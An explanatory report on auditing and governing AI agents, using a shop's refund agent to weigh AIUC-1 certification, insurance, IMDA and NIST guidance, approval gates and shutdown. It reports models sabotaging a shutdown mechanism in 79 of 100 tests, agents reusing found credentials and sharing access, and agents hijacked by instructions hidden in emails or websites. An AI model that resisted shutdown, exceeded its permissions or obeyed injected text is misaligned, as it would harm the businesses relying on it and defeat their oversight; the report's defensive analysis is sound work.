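Attackers also choose their cases, whereas the calculation assumes that cases arrive at random. In January 2025, NIST's testing centre showed how much this matters in an experiment on hijacking agents through hidden instructions. The baseline attack succeeded 11% of the time, while new attacks developed by red teamers for the experiment succeeded 81% of the time. An assessor who relied on the baseline would have underestimated the success rate of attacks by a factor of about seven.

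The experiment used models from 2024, so 81% is not an estimate for agents on sale in late 2026. More recent evidence suggests that the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. ToolSafe, the safeguard in Koch's 2026 preprint, still let through about a third of harmful tool calls under attack. That figure measures what a safeguard removes, so it can't be compared with the 81%. Trout and colleagues report sustained gains on benchmarks for honesty and harmlessness, but also find that agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their capabilities. Attackers are getting better tools too. Trout and colleagues note that in April 2026 Anthropic presented a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser.

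An attacker can improve the odds of success just by repeating the same technique. If each malicious email had an independent 0.15% chance of success, an attacker who sent 1,000 would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. A failure rate that is tolerable for honest mistakes can therefore be far too high for attacks. AIUC's programme partly allows for this because, according to Mindgard, it adds scenarios every quarter and has human testers try chains of attacks that scripts would miss.

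Tests can also differ from real use in ways unrelated to attackers. The scenarios are deliberately hard, so an agent may fail less often with ordinary customers, but it may fail more often on tasks that the tests omit. Tests that check one request at a time would miss the five $180 refunds on one order. A rate limit under D003.2 could catch them, but only if the shop had set a limit for each order and the tester tried to exceed it.

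Finally, the tests concern the agent as it was on the day of testing. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that many kinds of change should prompt a review of the affected controls, including a new model or model version, new instructions, new tools, wider permissions, higher approval thresholds and a larger customer base. Many of these changes are routine. If the vendor changes the agent's model a week after a quarterly test, customers could use an essentially untested agent for almost three months, unless the vendor tests the change itself.

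Agents can also change a lot in the year before a certificate expires. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. If a vendor kept up with that trend, its agent could handle tasks eight times as long by the time the certificate expired. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes on the old tasks, but customers will probably give them new tasks. AIUC recommends that an assurance record identify the tested configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, and any open findings. Buyers could then at least check whether the certificate covers the agent they are buying.

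### Insurance as a check on the standard

AIUC answers doubts about its tests partly with a financial argument. An insurer that covers an agent's losses wants tests that predict them, because lenient tests would lead it to charge too little and pay too many claims. Trout and colleagues point to 1894, when insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity. They argue that agents need something similar because the technology changes too fast for insurers to wait for years of loss data. Insurers could instead use an agent's test scores to help set the price.

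ElevenLabs bought the first such policy. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of an interview with AIUC's Rune Kvist, it covers data leaks and financial losses caused by hallucinations, and traditional insurers back it. Insurtech Insights describes it more broadly, as covering the actions of ElevenLabs' agents. The difference would matter to the shop, because the narrower coverage might include a payout under a returns policy its agent invented, but a payment made on the instructions of a malicious email is not clearly a data leak or a loss caused by hallucination.

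Critics object to the number of roles AIUC has. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zack Korman, a security researcher whose argument Zeltser summarises, sees a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them. That practice contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. TBPN Digest says that AIUC itself modelled its standard on SOC 2 and on the ratings of Moody's, one of those agencies.

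The auditor has similar incentives, because the vendor chooses it and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" reports have already threatened the credibility of SOC audits.

AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. How far this is true depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, says that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but designs and prices policies for a licensed partner, which pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, part of which may increase when losses are low. If this is right, AIUC would lose some future income after a year of heavy losses, while the partner would lose much more.

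The financial argument is therefore strongest for the partner insurer, which can demand better tests or stop backing the policies. It doesn't apply when a vendor gets certified without buying a policy, because no insurer then loses money if the tests were too easy. Exclusions weaken the argument further. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures of the underlying model providers, three of which account for over 80% of deployments. That is prudent for the insurer, but it removes the incentive to test for a failure that could affect many certified agents at once.

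Insurers also probably would not notice a weak standard quickly. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their clients' management of AI risk adequate. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Trout and colleagues take this gap as a sign that underwriters underestimate the risk, but it is only suggestive because the surveys had different respondents and questions.

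In its submission to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance. It said that its recommendations were vendor-neutral, that banks should be free to use equivalent methods, and that a certificate should inform a bank's judgment, never replace it. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or test methods can produce "correlated false confidence". These statements are fair, and AIUC deserves credit for making them to regulators, but disclosing its commercial interest does not change the roles it holds.

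More auditors now take part, which gives vendors a choice. Sensiba gained full accreditation in November 2026, but first it had to carry out an audit while AIUC observed, which it did at Cresta. This requirement provides some check on the auditor's competence, although AIUC does the checking. By contrast, Zeltser notes that accredited bodies certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001 and that the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, governs SOC 2.

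The AICPA and AIUC partnered in October 2026 to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA has long experience of setting rules for auditors, and its involvement could give the certificate some of the outside authority that Zeltser found missing. The partnership had not visibly changed the division of roles by early November, when Sensiba still described AIUC as the accrediting body. It would be a clearer improvement if a body without a stake in the standard accredited the auditors and someone other than AIUC ran at least some of the tests.

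### Does certification reduce harm?

There appears to be no published study comparing incidents in certified and uncertified agents, and no public claims data from policies based on AIUC-1, so it is unknown whether the certificate reduces harm. It plausibly does, because companies fix weaknesses on the way to getting it. For example, an agent is safer once it can no longer pay a new account. But a vendor might also treat the certificate as permission to give its agent more authority, which could cancel the benefit.

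Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database of incidents that combines public reports with policyholders' private data. They also propose a voluntary, anonymised reporting system at NIST, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data on medical malpractice claims and used it to improve practice. In their account, this helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths. The example gives some support to the idea that insurers can make a technology safer, but the project relied on real claims, which agent insurers have only just started to collect.

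Even with data, simply comparing certified and uncertified agents would be misleading. Companies such as UiPath and Fieldguide already held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates when they obtained AIUC-1, so they were probably more careful than average. Fewer incidents among certified agents might reflect that care rather than any effect of AIUC-1. A better study would follow the same agents before and after certification, count incidents per million actions, and compare them with similar agents whose vendors applied later. It would also need to count near misses, such as an oversized refund that the gate stopped. AIUC has proposed common categories for incidents and near misses, including a record of which control prevented or limited the loss. If vendors used these categories, researchers could start to find out which controls work.

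The small number of certified agents would limit such a study for some time. If 20 of them went a year without a serious incident, the same calculation as before would put the upper bound on the rate of serious incidents at about 14% per agent per year, and the rate for uncertified agents might well be no higher than that.

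## Early 2026: extending the govern, map, measure and manage functions to agents

A company can set control objectives for its agents without applying for a certificate, and by early 2026 it could draw on several free guides to do so. It could order the work by the AI RMF's four functions: deciding who is responsible (govern), finding out what the agent can do (map), testing it (measure) and controlling it (manage).

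Two of the more detailed guides come from Singapore. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) present the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, which derives an agent's controls from what the agent can do. Two of the three work at GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services. In January 2026 another agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), published a broader guide, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. The government launched it at Davos as the first of its kind, according to the digital ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). In May IMDA published a revision drawing on feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus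 Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

Neither Singapore guide follows the NIST functions. IMDA's guide has its own four headings, which cover bounding risks in advance, human accountability, technical controls and users' responsibilities. Most of the advice still fits under the NIST functions, so the shop could use it to write a profile for its refund agent.

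### Govern: an owner and a level of autonomy

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility for an agent among the leaders who decide what it may do, the product team that builds it, the security team that tests it and the staff who use it. PwC Singapore, one of IMDA's case studies, uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports. Its developers maintain the application, but a "use case owner" in the business remains accountable for how people use it and for arranging human oversight.

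At the shop, the head of customer service would own the refund agent. An auditor could ask the shop who the owner is, then ask that person how much the agent may refund and who can raise the limit. If the owner doesn't know, the shop has named someone responsible for the agent who isn't managing it in practice.

The owner also has to decide how much the agent may do unasked. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself what to do. A refund agent that follows a fixed script has little autonomy. But if its credentials permit any payment to anyone, its action-space is very large, and a malicious email that gets it to abandon the script could be expensive.

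IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or only observes. The refund agent is at the third degree because a supervisor approves only refunds above a set amount. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) also describes four stages, but they run from agents that only give advice to agents that work independently within audited limits. MSD, a drug company in IMDA's case studies, uses five levels. A profile from UC Berkeley has six, L0 to L5, according to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*. Because the scales differ, a supplier that calls its agent "level 3" tells a buyer very little unless it names the scale.

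The scales also don't specify when an agent may move up. Cheng and colleagues sensibly want progression to depend on demonstrated reliability, but the shop would have to decide how much is enough. By the rule of three, even 1,000 correct refunds in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.3%. They illustrate their stages with a customer-service email agent much like the shop's, but make clear that the example is not a test.

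A single level for the whole agent is probably too coarse. IMDA reports that Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for internal IT requests, sets the level separately for each type of request. It scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent now resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer has to approve the fix. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This arrangement is easier to audit than a single level because each type of request has a rule that the agent either follows or breaks.

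IMDA also addresses delegated authority, which does not fit naturally into the AI RMF. It recommends that an agent's authority be limited in scope and time and that, by default, the agent be unable to pass it on. People should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves, and the organisation should record each grant of authority. Under these recommendations, the shop's second agent, which traces parcels, may not issue refunds, even at the refund agent's request, unless somebody at the shop has separately authorised it to do so.

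### Map: what the agent can do and whether the shop can undo it

The next step is the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommended. Khoo and colleagues suggest organising it by capability instead of by tool. A list of tools soon becomes long and out of date, because several tools may allow the same action and one tool may allow many.

For the refund agent, the inventory might begin like this:

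| What the agent does | What is at stake | Can the shop undo it? | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| looks up an order | the customer's address and purchases | nothing to undo, unless the agent passes the data on | the agent |
| answers a customer | personal data and promises the shop must keep | no | the agent, with fixed templates for routine replies |
| issues a refund | the shop's money | only if it can recover the money | the agent up to a limit, then a supervisor |
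| hands a lost parcel to the second agent | order data | only until the second agent acts | the agent, for tracing only |
| changes the payment account's settings | everything in the account | partly | a person; the agent has no access |

The column on undoing actions needs the most care. Dayos counts requests for system access among its fully reversible tasks. An administrator can withdraw access the agent granted by mistake, but cannot undo what somebody read in the meantime. The inventory should therefore cover the consequences of an action as well as the setting it changes. IMDA makes a similar point about contracts and sales, which create obligations that outlast the original mistake.

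IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system. At the shop, the trace would run from the text of a customer's email, which the agent reads, to the payment service, because that text can influence a refund request. A list of tools would show the mailbox and the payment service separately, so a reader might miss the path between them.

Other agents belong in the inventory too. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Each could pass its own tests, and the first would still promise customers refunds that the second blocks.

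#### From capabilities to controls

The ARC framework turns the inventory into a list of controls by linking each capability to its risks and each risk to recommended controls. To enter the register, a risk must have a source (a component, the system's design or a capability), a failure mode and a resulting harm. The three failure modes are a mistake by the agent, manipulation of the agent by an outsider, and a tool malfunction.

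The refund agent has the capability that Khoo and colleagues call "Business Transactions". One risk of this capability, RISK-032, is that the agent makes transactions outside its approval thresholds or authorisation limits. The register recommends that the user explicitly confirm each transaction, that someone confirm risky ones through a separate channel, and that the agent only propose transactions while a separate program executes them. The last recommendation is essentially the shop's refund gate. Because the agent never holds the power to pay, a persuasive email cannot make it pay.

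Each control has one of three levels. Organisations must adopt level 0 controls, should adopt or adapt level 1 controls, and may reserve level 2 controls for high-risk systems. The levels are not entirely consistent. Human approval before "high-impact actions" is at level 1 under some risks, while human confirmation before "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" is at level 0 under another risk. Two assessors could cite different entries and disagree about whether the shop must require human approval for such actions.

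A larger problem is the filter between risks and controls. The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and has to address only the risks that reach its own threshold on both. In an invented example, a company with thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood reduces 38 risks for a research agent to 10, with 17 controls. (The example cites risks numbered up to 54, although the published register stops at 46, so it seems to use a different edition.)

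Suppose the shop used the same thresholds and scored unauthorised refunds at 4 for impact and 3 for likelihood. The filter would remove this risk, and the shop would have no reason to add a refund gate unless another risk required one. The thresholds in a second invented example, 3 and 3, would keep the risk in. An auditor can check that the shop gave reasons for its scores, but could hardly prove that a 3 should have been a 4. The filter also removes rare but catastrophic risks, which are some of the most important for an agent with payment credentials.

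The register's harm categories include data breaches, service failures, criminal activity, offensive content and misinformation, but not financial loss, which matters to the shop. The omission is probably harmless for refunds, since RISK-032 mentions financial loss in its description, but a team that used the categories to think of new risks could miss other financial ones. Khoo and colleagues describe the categories as a heuristic and acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically.

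### Measure: scope, overrides and stopping time

Three measurements would tell an auditor much of what the accuracy of the agent's replies cannot.

One metric is the share of the agent's tool calls that are out of scope, meaning that they go beyond what the shop permits. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent calls the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs and in the right order, and setting alerts for attempts at unauthorised access. The shop should count attempts and completed actions separately so that it can distinguish changes in the agent's behaviour from failures of its controls. If 30 of 10,000 calls are out of scope and the gate stops 29 of them, the attempt rate is 0.3% and the completion rate is 0.01%. If attempts suddenly rise after a model update, the shop should investigate even if all of them failed.

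Two of IMDA's case studies show how to look for such failures before customers find them. Knovel, a consultancy, tested whether an internal agent at a property company would reveal data to staff who weren't authorised to see it. The testers covered four business domains with seven user accounts, and asked about restricted topics increasingly indirectly over several turns. They then compared the answers with those that authorised users received. The shop could do the same with two customer accounts, using one to ask about the other's order.

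The second is a joint test by Google and Singapore government agencies of agents that operate a web browser. When the agent filled in applications for social assistance, it included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to use everything it had been given. In some tests with malicious websites, it also opened arbitrary web addresses, following instructions in the text it was reading.

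The override rate is the share of the agent's proposals that a supervisor rejects or changes. IMDA warns that a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and that very short review times may mean the reviewer is tired or trusts the agent too readily. But a good agent would also produce a low rate. If a shop's supervisor approves 398 of 400 refunds in an average of four seconds each, she may be rubber-stamping them, or the agent may be proposing the right refunds. The shop could find out by mixing in 20 refund requests that clearly break its returns policy. If she rejects 19 of them, the low override rate is reassuring, but if she approves 15, her review does little to stop bad refunds.

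The third measurement is the time it takes to stop the agent and everything it has delegated. It should run from when somebody presses the stop button until the last refund goes out, whichever agent sends it. If the refund agent stops after five seconds but the parcel-tracing agent keeps paying refunds for two minutes, the stopping time is two minutes.

Neither Singapore guide sets a time limit. IMDA recommends matching the intervention to the alert, from a scheduled review to a temporary halt to termination. The ARC register requires immediate interruption only for agents that operate a computer through its screen and mouse. For others, the closest control is a circuit breaker that prevents failures from spreading between agents. The shop can work out its own limit from the loss it is willing to bear:

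longest acceptable stopping time = acceptable loss ÷ (refunds per minute × largest refund without approval)

Suppose the agent can issue 40 refunds a minute when enough requests are waiting. At $200 each, it could pay out $8,000 a minute, so a shop willing to lose at most $2,000 would have to stop it within 15 seconds. If the agent needed approval for refunds above $50, the shop would have a minute.

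### Manage: approval gates, spending limits, shutdown and rollback

IMDA suggests human approval for irreversible actions, including payments. Taken literally, this would require a supervisor to approve every refund. If the shop pays 120 refunds on an ordinary day and each review takes a minute, she would spend two hours on reviews. If only refunds above $50 need approval, and those are one in ten, she would spend 12 minutes. She is also more likely to read 12 requests properly than 120. The threshold should therefore depend on both how much the shop can afford to lose and how many cases staff can review carefully.

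IMDA prefers limits that software enforces through fixed rules over limits written in the agent's instructions. It also recommends refusing an action by default if the approval system fails or no supervisor is available. This default will delay some legitimate refunds, but an attacker could otherwise avoid review by waiting until no supervisor was available.

Approvals also need to expire. Tencent's coding agent, another of IMDA's case studies, must get approval again in each new session before it edits files. It can also require fresh approval for a suspicious command even if the user has already approved a similar one. The shop could apply the same idea by requiring approval for every refund after the first on an order, whatever the amount. Four of the five $180 refunds that passed the original gate would then have needed a supervisor's approval.

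The best example of a spending limit in IMDA's guide comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs the monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, equal to the base salaries plus a margin, and the system blocks anything above it. Similarly, a shop that normally refunds $2,400 a day could set a daily ceiling of $3,000, above which its agent would need a person's approval. The case study is the company's own account, but an outsider could test such a ceiling in an afternoon.

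Shutting down an agent requires a plan for its unfinished work, because without one the person who can stop it has a reason to hesitate. IMDA mentions fallback solutions alongside termination, and at the shop this would mean passing waiting emails to staff.

Rollback is harder because the shop cannot reverse a payment the way it restores an old version of a file, but it can delay the payment. If the gate held every approved refund for 30 minutes, the shop could cancel the whole queue after discovering a fault. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since card refunds usually take days to arrive.

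The extension for the refund agent could then include these control objectives:

| Function | Control objective | What an auditor would check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Govern | No agent issues refunds beyond the authority that its named owner has granted it | the record of each grant, and an attempted refund by the parcel-tracing agent |
| Map | The agent can reach no tool or data that the inventory omits | the inventory against the agent's live connections |
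| Measure | Staff can stop refunds by every agent within one minute | a timed test while both agents are working |
| Manage | Without approval, no refund exceeds $50 and the day's total does not exceed $3,000 | the gate's settings and log, and attempts to break both limits |

All four pass the two-part test, but the figures are the shop's own, and an auditor could still argue that they are too generous.

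### Three objections to the Berkeley profile

The proposal that follows the AI RMF most closely is a 55-page profile for agents, published by UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in February 2026. The description below comes from a Stanford Law School commentary, which calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for managing agents' risks but criticizes its controls as inadequate. The commentary also promotes its author's own catalogue of 48 controls and draws on it for a remedy to each fault. It reports no tests of those controls, so its objections deserve more attention than its remedies.

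#### Checkpoints come too late

Under MAP 3.5, the profile recommends checkpoints that trigger human review after a set number of calls to outside software or a set time without supervision. The commentary argues that the agent has already made the important decisions by then, and proposes requiring approval before sensitive actions instead.

Assume that refunds above $200 always need approval. At 40 refunds a minute, the refund agent reaches a checkpoint set at 100 refunds after two and a half minutes, and may have paid out up to $20,000 by then. The table compares the worst cases under the same assumption.

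| Arrangement | Most that can leave without approval in the first 100 refunds | Most that can leave in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint after 100 refunds; the agent continues during the review | $20,000 | $480,000, if the review takes the rest of the hour |
| Checkpoint after 100 refunds; the agent pauses | $20,000 | $20,000, until somebody restarts it |
| Approval gate above $50 | $5,000 | $120,000 |
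| Approval gate above $50 and a daily ceiling of $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The commentary is right about the first 100 refunds, where the gate cuts the possible loss by three quarters. Over an hour, though, the gate alone can do worse than a checkpoint that pauses the agent, because it lets any number of small refunds through. Only the ceiling caps the total, but an attacker who used up the day's $3,000 would also delay refunds to honest customers.

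The best defense of checkpoints is that they can catch patterns that no single action reveals. A gate on refunds would not stop an agent that looks up 500 orders without answering any of the customers, but a reviewer would see at once that something was wrong. The shop can also place a checkpoint earlier, such as after ten refunds, when the agent could have paid out at most $2,000. Some of the profile's triggers are not numerical, such as a request outside the agent's scope, which could stop the agent before it acts.

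Even if an agent's reasoning is continuous, each refund is a separate request to the payment service, where the shop can count, hold or refuse it. This counts against the commentary's further claim that agents don't work in discrete steps where a checkpoint could fit, a claim that would also rule out approval gates. The shop would be better off using gates and ceilings for money, and checkpoints for actions that are harmless individually.

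#### Stopping one agent does not stop the others

The profile recommends automatic shutdown when an agent crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards against agents that try to avoid either. Stanford Law School's commentary objects that an agent may already have passed tasks and credentials to other agents, which keep working after it stops. The objection is sound for any shutdown test that covers only the first agent, and it is the reason to measure stopping time up to the last refund.

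But the shop can stop the payments without finding every agent. If all refunds go through one program, as the ARC register recommends, shutting down that program stops them no matter who requested them. Authority that expires, as IMDA recommends, limits what a forgotten agent can do later. Neither measure would stop the courier's agent from sending an email from the courier's own systems, so the shop would still need a way to recall tasks it had given to outsiders.

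The profile cites evidence that models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 tests. The commentary doesn't identify the models or the conditions, so the figure can't be taken as an estimate for the shop's agent. It is still a good reason to put the stop at the payment service, where it works without the agent's cooperation.

#### Fixed permissions don't fit a changing scope

Agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate tasks in ways nobody specified at deployment. The commentary argues that the profile's role-based permissions and least privilege suit only static systems, and proposes a filter that checks each action in real time.

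His filter, however, enforces lists of allowed actions that somebody has to write in advance. Like the refund gate, it checks actions as they happen, but against a fixed boundary. There is also a good case for fixed boundaries. The refund agent can change its plan any number of times while the $50 limit stays the same. If a case needs more than $50, the agent can ask a supervisor, so a person still decides whether to widen its scope.

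The objection still partly holds where one set of permissions has to cover many tasks. An agent that may need to look up any customer's order can read all of them, even though each email requires only one. IMDA accepts that current authorisation systems, which set scopes in advance, handle this poorly. Narrower permissions for each task would help, but many companies would first need better ways to identify agents and issue credentials.

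### Microsoft's assessment of its own toolkit

A company doesn't have to build all these controls itself. Microsoft publishes the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that can enforce rules on agents' actions, keep tamper-evident logs and shut agents down. Microsoft's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2026) maps the toolkit to the framework and reports that it fully addresses 12 of 19 subcategories and partly addresses the other seven. Microsoft describes this as an internal self-assessment, not an audit or a certification.

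The 19 items are the AI RMF's categories, not its 72 subcategories, so an entry can leave out subcategories that matter for agents. MAP 3, for example, includes subcategories on application scope and human oversight, but Microsoft treats it as a question of costs and benefits. Microsoft rates the category as partly addressed because the toolkit has no model for calculating financial returns. It also reports that checking a single rule typically takes 0.011 milliseconds, which means a gate need not slow the agent down. The entry doesn't cover whether the toolkit helps the shop define the agent's scope or arrange oversight.

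Some of Microsoft's categories also differ in content from NIST's. NIST covers third-party software and data under GOVERN 6, but Microsoft assesses them under GOVERN 4 and uses GOVERN 6 for compliance with other rules, citing its own mapping documents as evidence. The count of zero gaps is also generous, because Microsoft counts MAP 5, on effects on people, as partly addressed while listing several features as missing, including any test for bias.

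"Fully addressed" means that Microsoft has written working code for the category, with tests and documentation, not that any company has configured it well. The toolkit can run in strict, permissive or audit mode, and a shop could install it without entering a refund limit. An auditor could use the mapping to find the relevant feature, but would then have to check the shop's settings and request a $60 refund to see whether the gate holds it.

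## 2026: security controls for agents' identity, permissions and actions

A refund gate can apply the right limit only if it can identify which agent sent a request and whose authority the agent is using. Companies already control what staff and ordinary software can do through identity and access management, which covers accounts, credentials and permissions. Agents are harder to manage this way because they choose their own steps and often work under someone else's login. In 2026 NIST and the security agencies of five countries began to publish advice on adapting identity and access management to agents.

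### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched the initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars: agent standards that industry develops, with US leadership in the international standards bodies; open-source protocols that a community of developers maintains; and research on agents' security and identity. The aims are commercial as well as protective. CAISI wants people to adopt agents with confidence and agents from different suppliers to work together, and it hopes to cement US dominance in the technology.

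The initiative is a programme of work, so an auditor can't check an agent against it. Its pillar on protocols could still greatly affect audits. If the protocol between the refund agent and the payment service has no field for the person who delegated the task, the payment service can't log that person's name, however careful the shop is.

The initiative began largely with consultation. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) covers the replies to CAISI's questions on agent security. Commenters wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards. Two NIST projects, one on overlays and one on identity, are more promising sources of text that an auditor could use.

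### Overlays for agents

The overlays start from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies use to protect their systems. For each control it selects, NIST can fill in values that the catalogue leaves open and explain how the control applies to the system the overlay covers.

The catalogue's least-privilege control, AC-6, for example, already limits users, and programs acting for them, to the access their tasks need. An overlay for agents could add that access ends when the task does, and that the limit also covers tools an agent discovers while running. The shop would still set its own figure for refunds.

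This method helps auditors because a companion document, SP 800-53A, lists what to examine, whom to interview and what to test for each control. Two assessors who follow it should therefore look for much the same evidence, which the AI RMF's subcategories do not ensure.

NIST proposes five overlays, which cover generative assistants, predictive systems, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The refund agent alone would fall under the single-agent overlay, but once it passes lost-parcel cases to a second agent, the shop would need the group overlay.

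NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026 and changed the project's name from COSAiS to COSIS, but neither agent overlay was available there. The only overlay text to download was an annotated outline for predictive systems, dating from January. The project's concept paper had appeared in August 2025, so after 14 months an auditor of agents still had only the general catalogue.

The overlays may also leave out some of the shop's risks, because NIST focuses them on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional aims of information security. An email that tricks the agent into paying a stranger is clearly a security matter, but the overlays may not cover an agent that misreads the returns policy and pays out $20,000 with valid credentials.

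### The identity project's first questions

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds working examples of security systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. Its project on agents began with a concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which divides the subject into identification, authentication and authorisation. At the shop, identification gives the refund agent its own name, authentication lets the payment gate verify that a request comes from that agent, and authorisation determines what the agent may do.

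Booth and colleagues propose to build on standards that companies already use for people and software.

| Standard | What it does | Possible use at the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPIFFE and its implementation SPIRE | give a running program a cryptographic identity | the gate can recognise the refund agent |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | issue tokens, which are digital passes for limited access | the agent can request refunds without the payment account's password |
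| OpenID Connect | conveys proof that somebody has logged in | the gate knows which supervisor approved a refund |
| SCIM | creates, updates and removes accounts across systems | retiring the agent also removes its accounts |
| Next Generation Access Control | represents access rules as a graph of users, objects and attributes | the agent can open only the order it is working on |

MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, relies on OAuth and OpenID Connect for access, so a company that already manages its OAuth tokens well can better control its agents.

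Booth and colleagues ask the public several questions that have no settled answer. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict when it is deployed. Another is what happens when an agent combines data. For example, an order record contains a customer's address, and her email may mention that she is away until the 20th. A member of staff might reasonably see either one, but together they show that the house at that address is empty.

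Another question is how to achieve non-repudiation, which means that nobody can credibly deny having taken or authorised an action. If a supervisor denies approving a disputed refund, a log entry marked "approved" does not prove that she did. The shop needs a record that only her credentials could have produced.

The concept paper limits the project to agents inside an organisation and defers work on outside agents from untrusted sources. For the shop, this would exclude a customer's AI assistant requesting a refund. One of the early decisions NIST's NCCoE made after the consultation was to widen the scope to include agents that consumers use, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

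The consultation drew about 650 emailed responses, most with dozens of pages of attachments. Respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards or extensions of existing ones, but most favored extensions. By autumn, the NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page offered a summary of the comments and invited further feedback on a rolling basis.

### Old habits that agents make worse

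NIST's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) draws on those comments to describe five common practices that weaken control over agents. Most of the problems it covers are decades old, but agents act faster than people and try more routes to a goal.

People often let an agent use their password, which makes it unclear from the payment records who made a payment, just as when two agents share credentials. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. AIUC-1's identity controls of April 2026 have the same aim.

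Companies also give agents API keys, which are fixed passwords for software, or tokens that remain valid for months. Anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and developers often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that work for only one service. It also mentions DPoP, which ties a token to a secret key held by the agent, so a thief who copies the token from a log can't use it without that secret key.

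NIST (2026) published final guidelines on protecting tokens on 15 September, probably the finished version of a draft that the August post recommends. The guidelines apply to tokens generally, so the shop can check how it stores its own without waiting for an agent overlay.

Overly broad access is harder to fix, because narrowing one agent's permissions may not be enough. NIST warns that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a weakness or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. For example, Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found working credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and passed access information to one another. An auditor who reads only the refund agent's permissions would miss a payment password in an old file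 on the same server, so the auditor also has to search for such files.

A fourth practice is to run an agent on an employee's computer under her own account, which can defeat an approval gate. If the supervisor runs the refund agent under her login, which can also approve refunds, the agent may be able to approve its own requests. The log would show a request and an approval that both appear valid. An assessor should test for this by trying to approve a refund with the agent's credentials.

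NIST's last warning is that people who receive too many approval requests start to click "allow" without reading them. Many companies see human approval as the safest control. Suppose the refund agent handles 300 emails a day and asks permission for each of three database lookups per email. At ten seconds each, the 900 requests would take two and a half hours, and the reviewer could easily miss the 12 refunds among them that deserve attention. One remedy NIST mentions is an approved "flight plan", in which a person authorises a planned series of actions together.

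### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the agencies advise organisations to begin with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

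The shop could follow this advice by letting its agent report only parcel status for the first month, then adding replies about returns, then refunds up to $20, and finally refunds up to $50. To check whether the shop expanded access based on evidence, an auditor could compare the date of each new permission with the test results the shop had at the time. However, "low-risk" and "broad" are matters of judgment, and two assessors might disagree about whether the first refunds came too soon.

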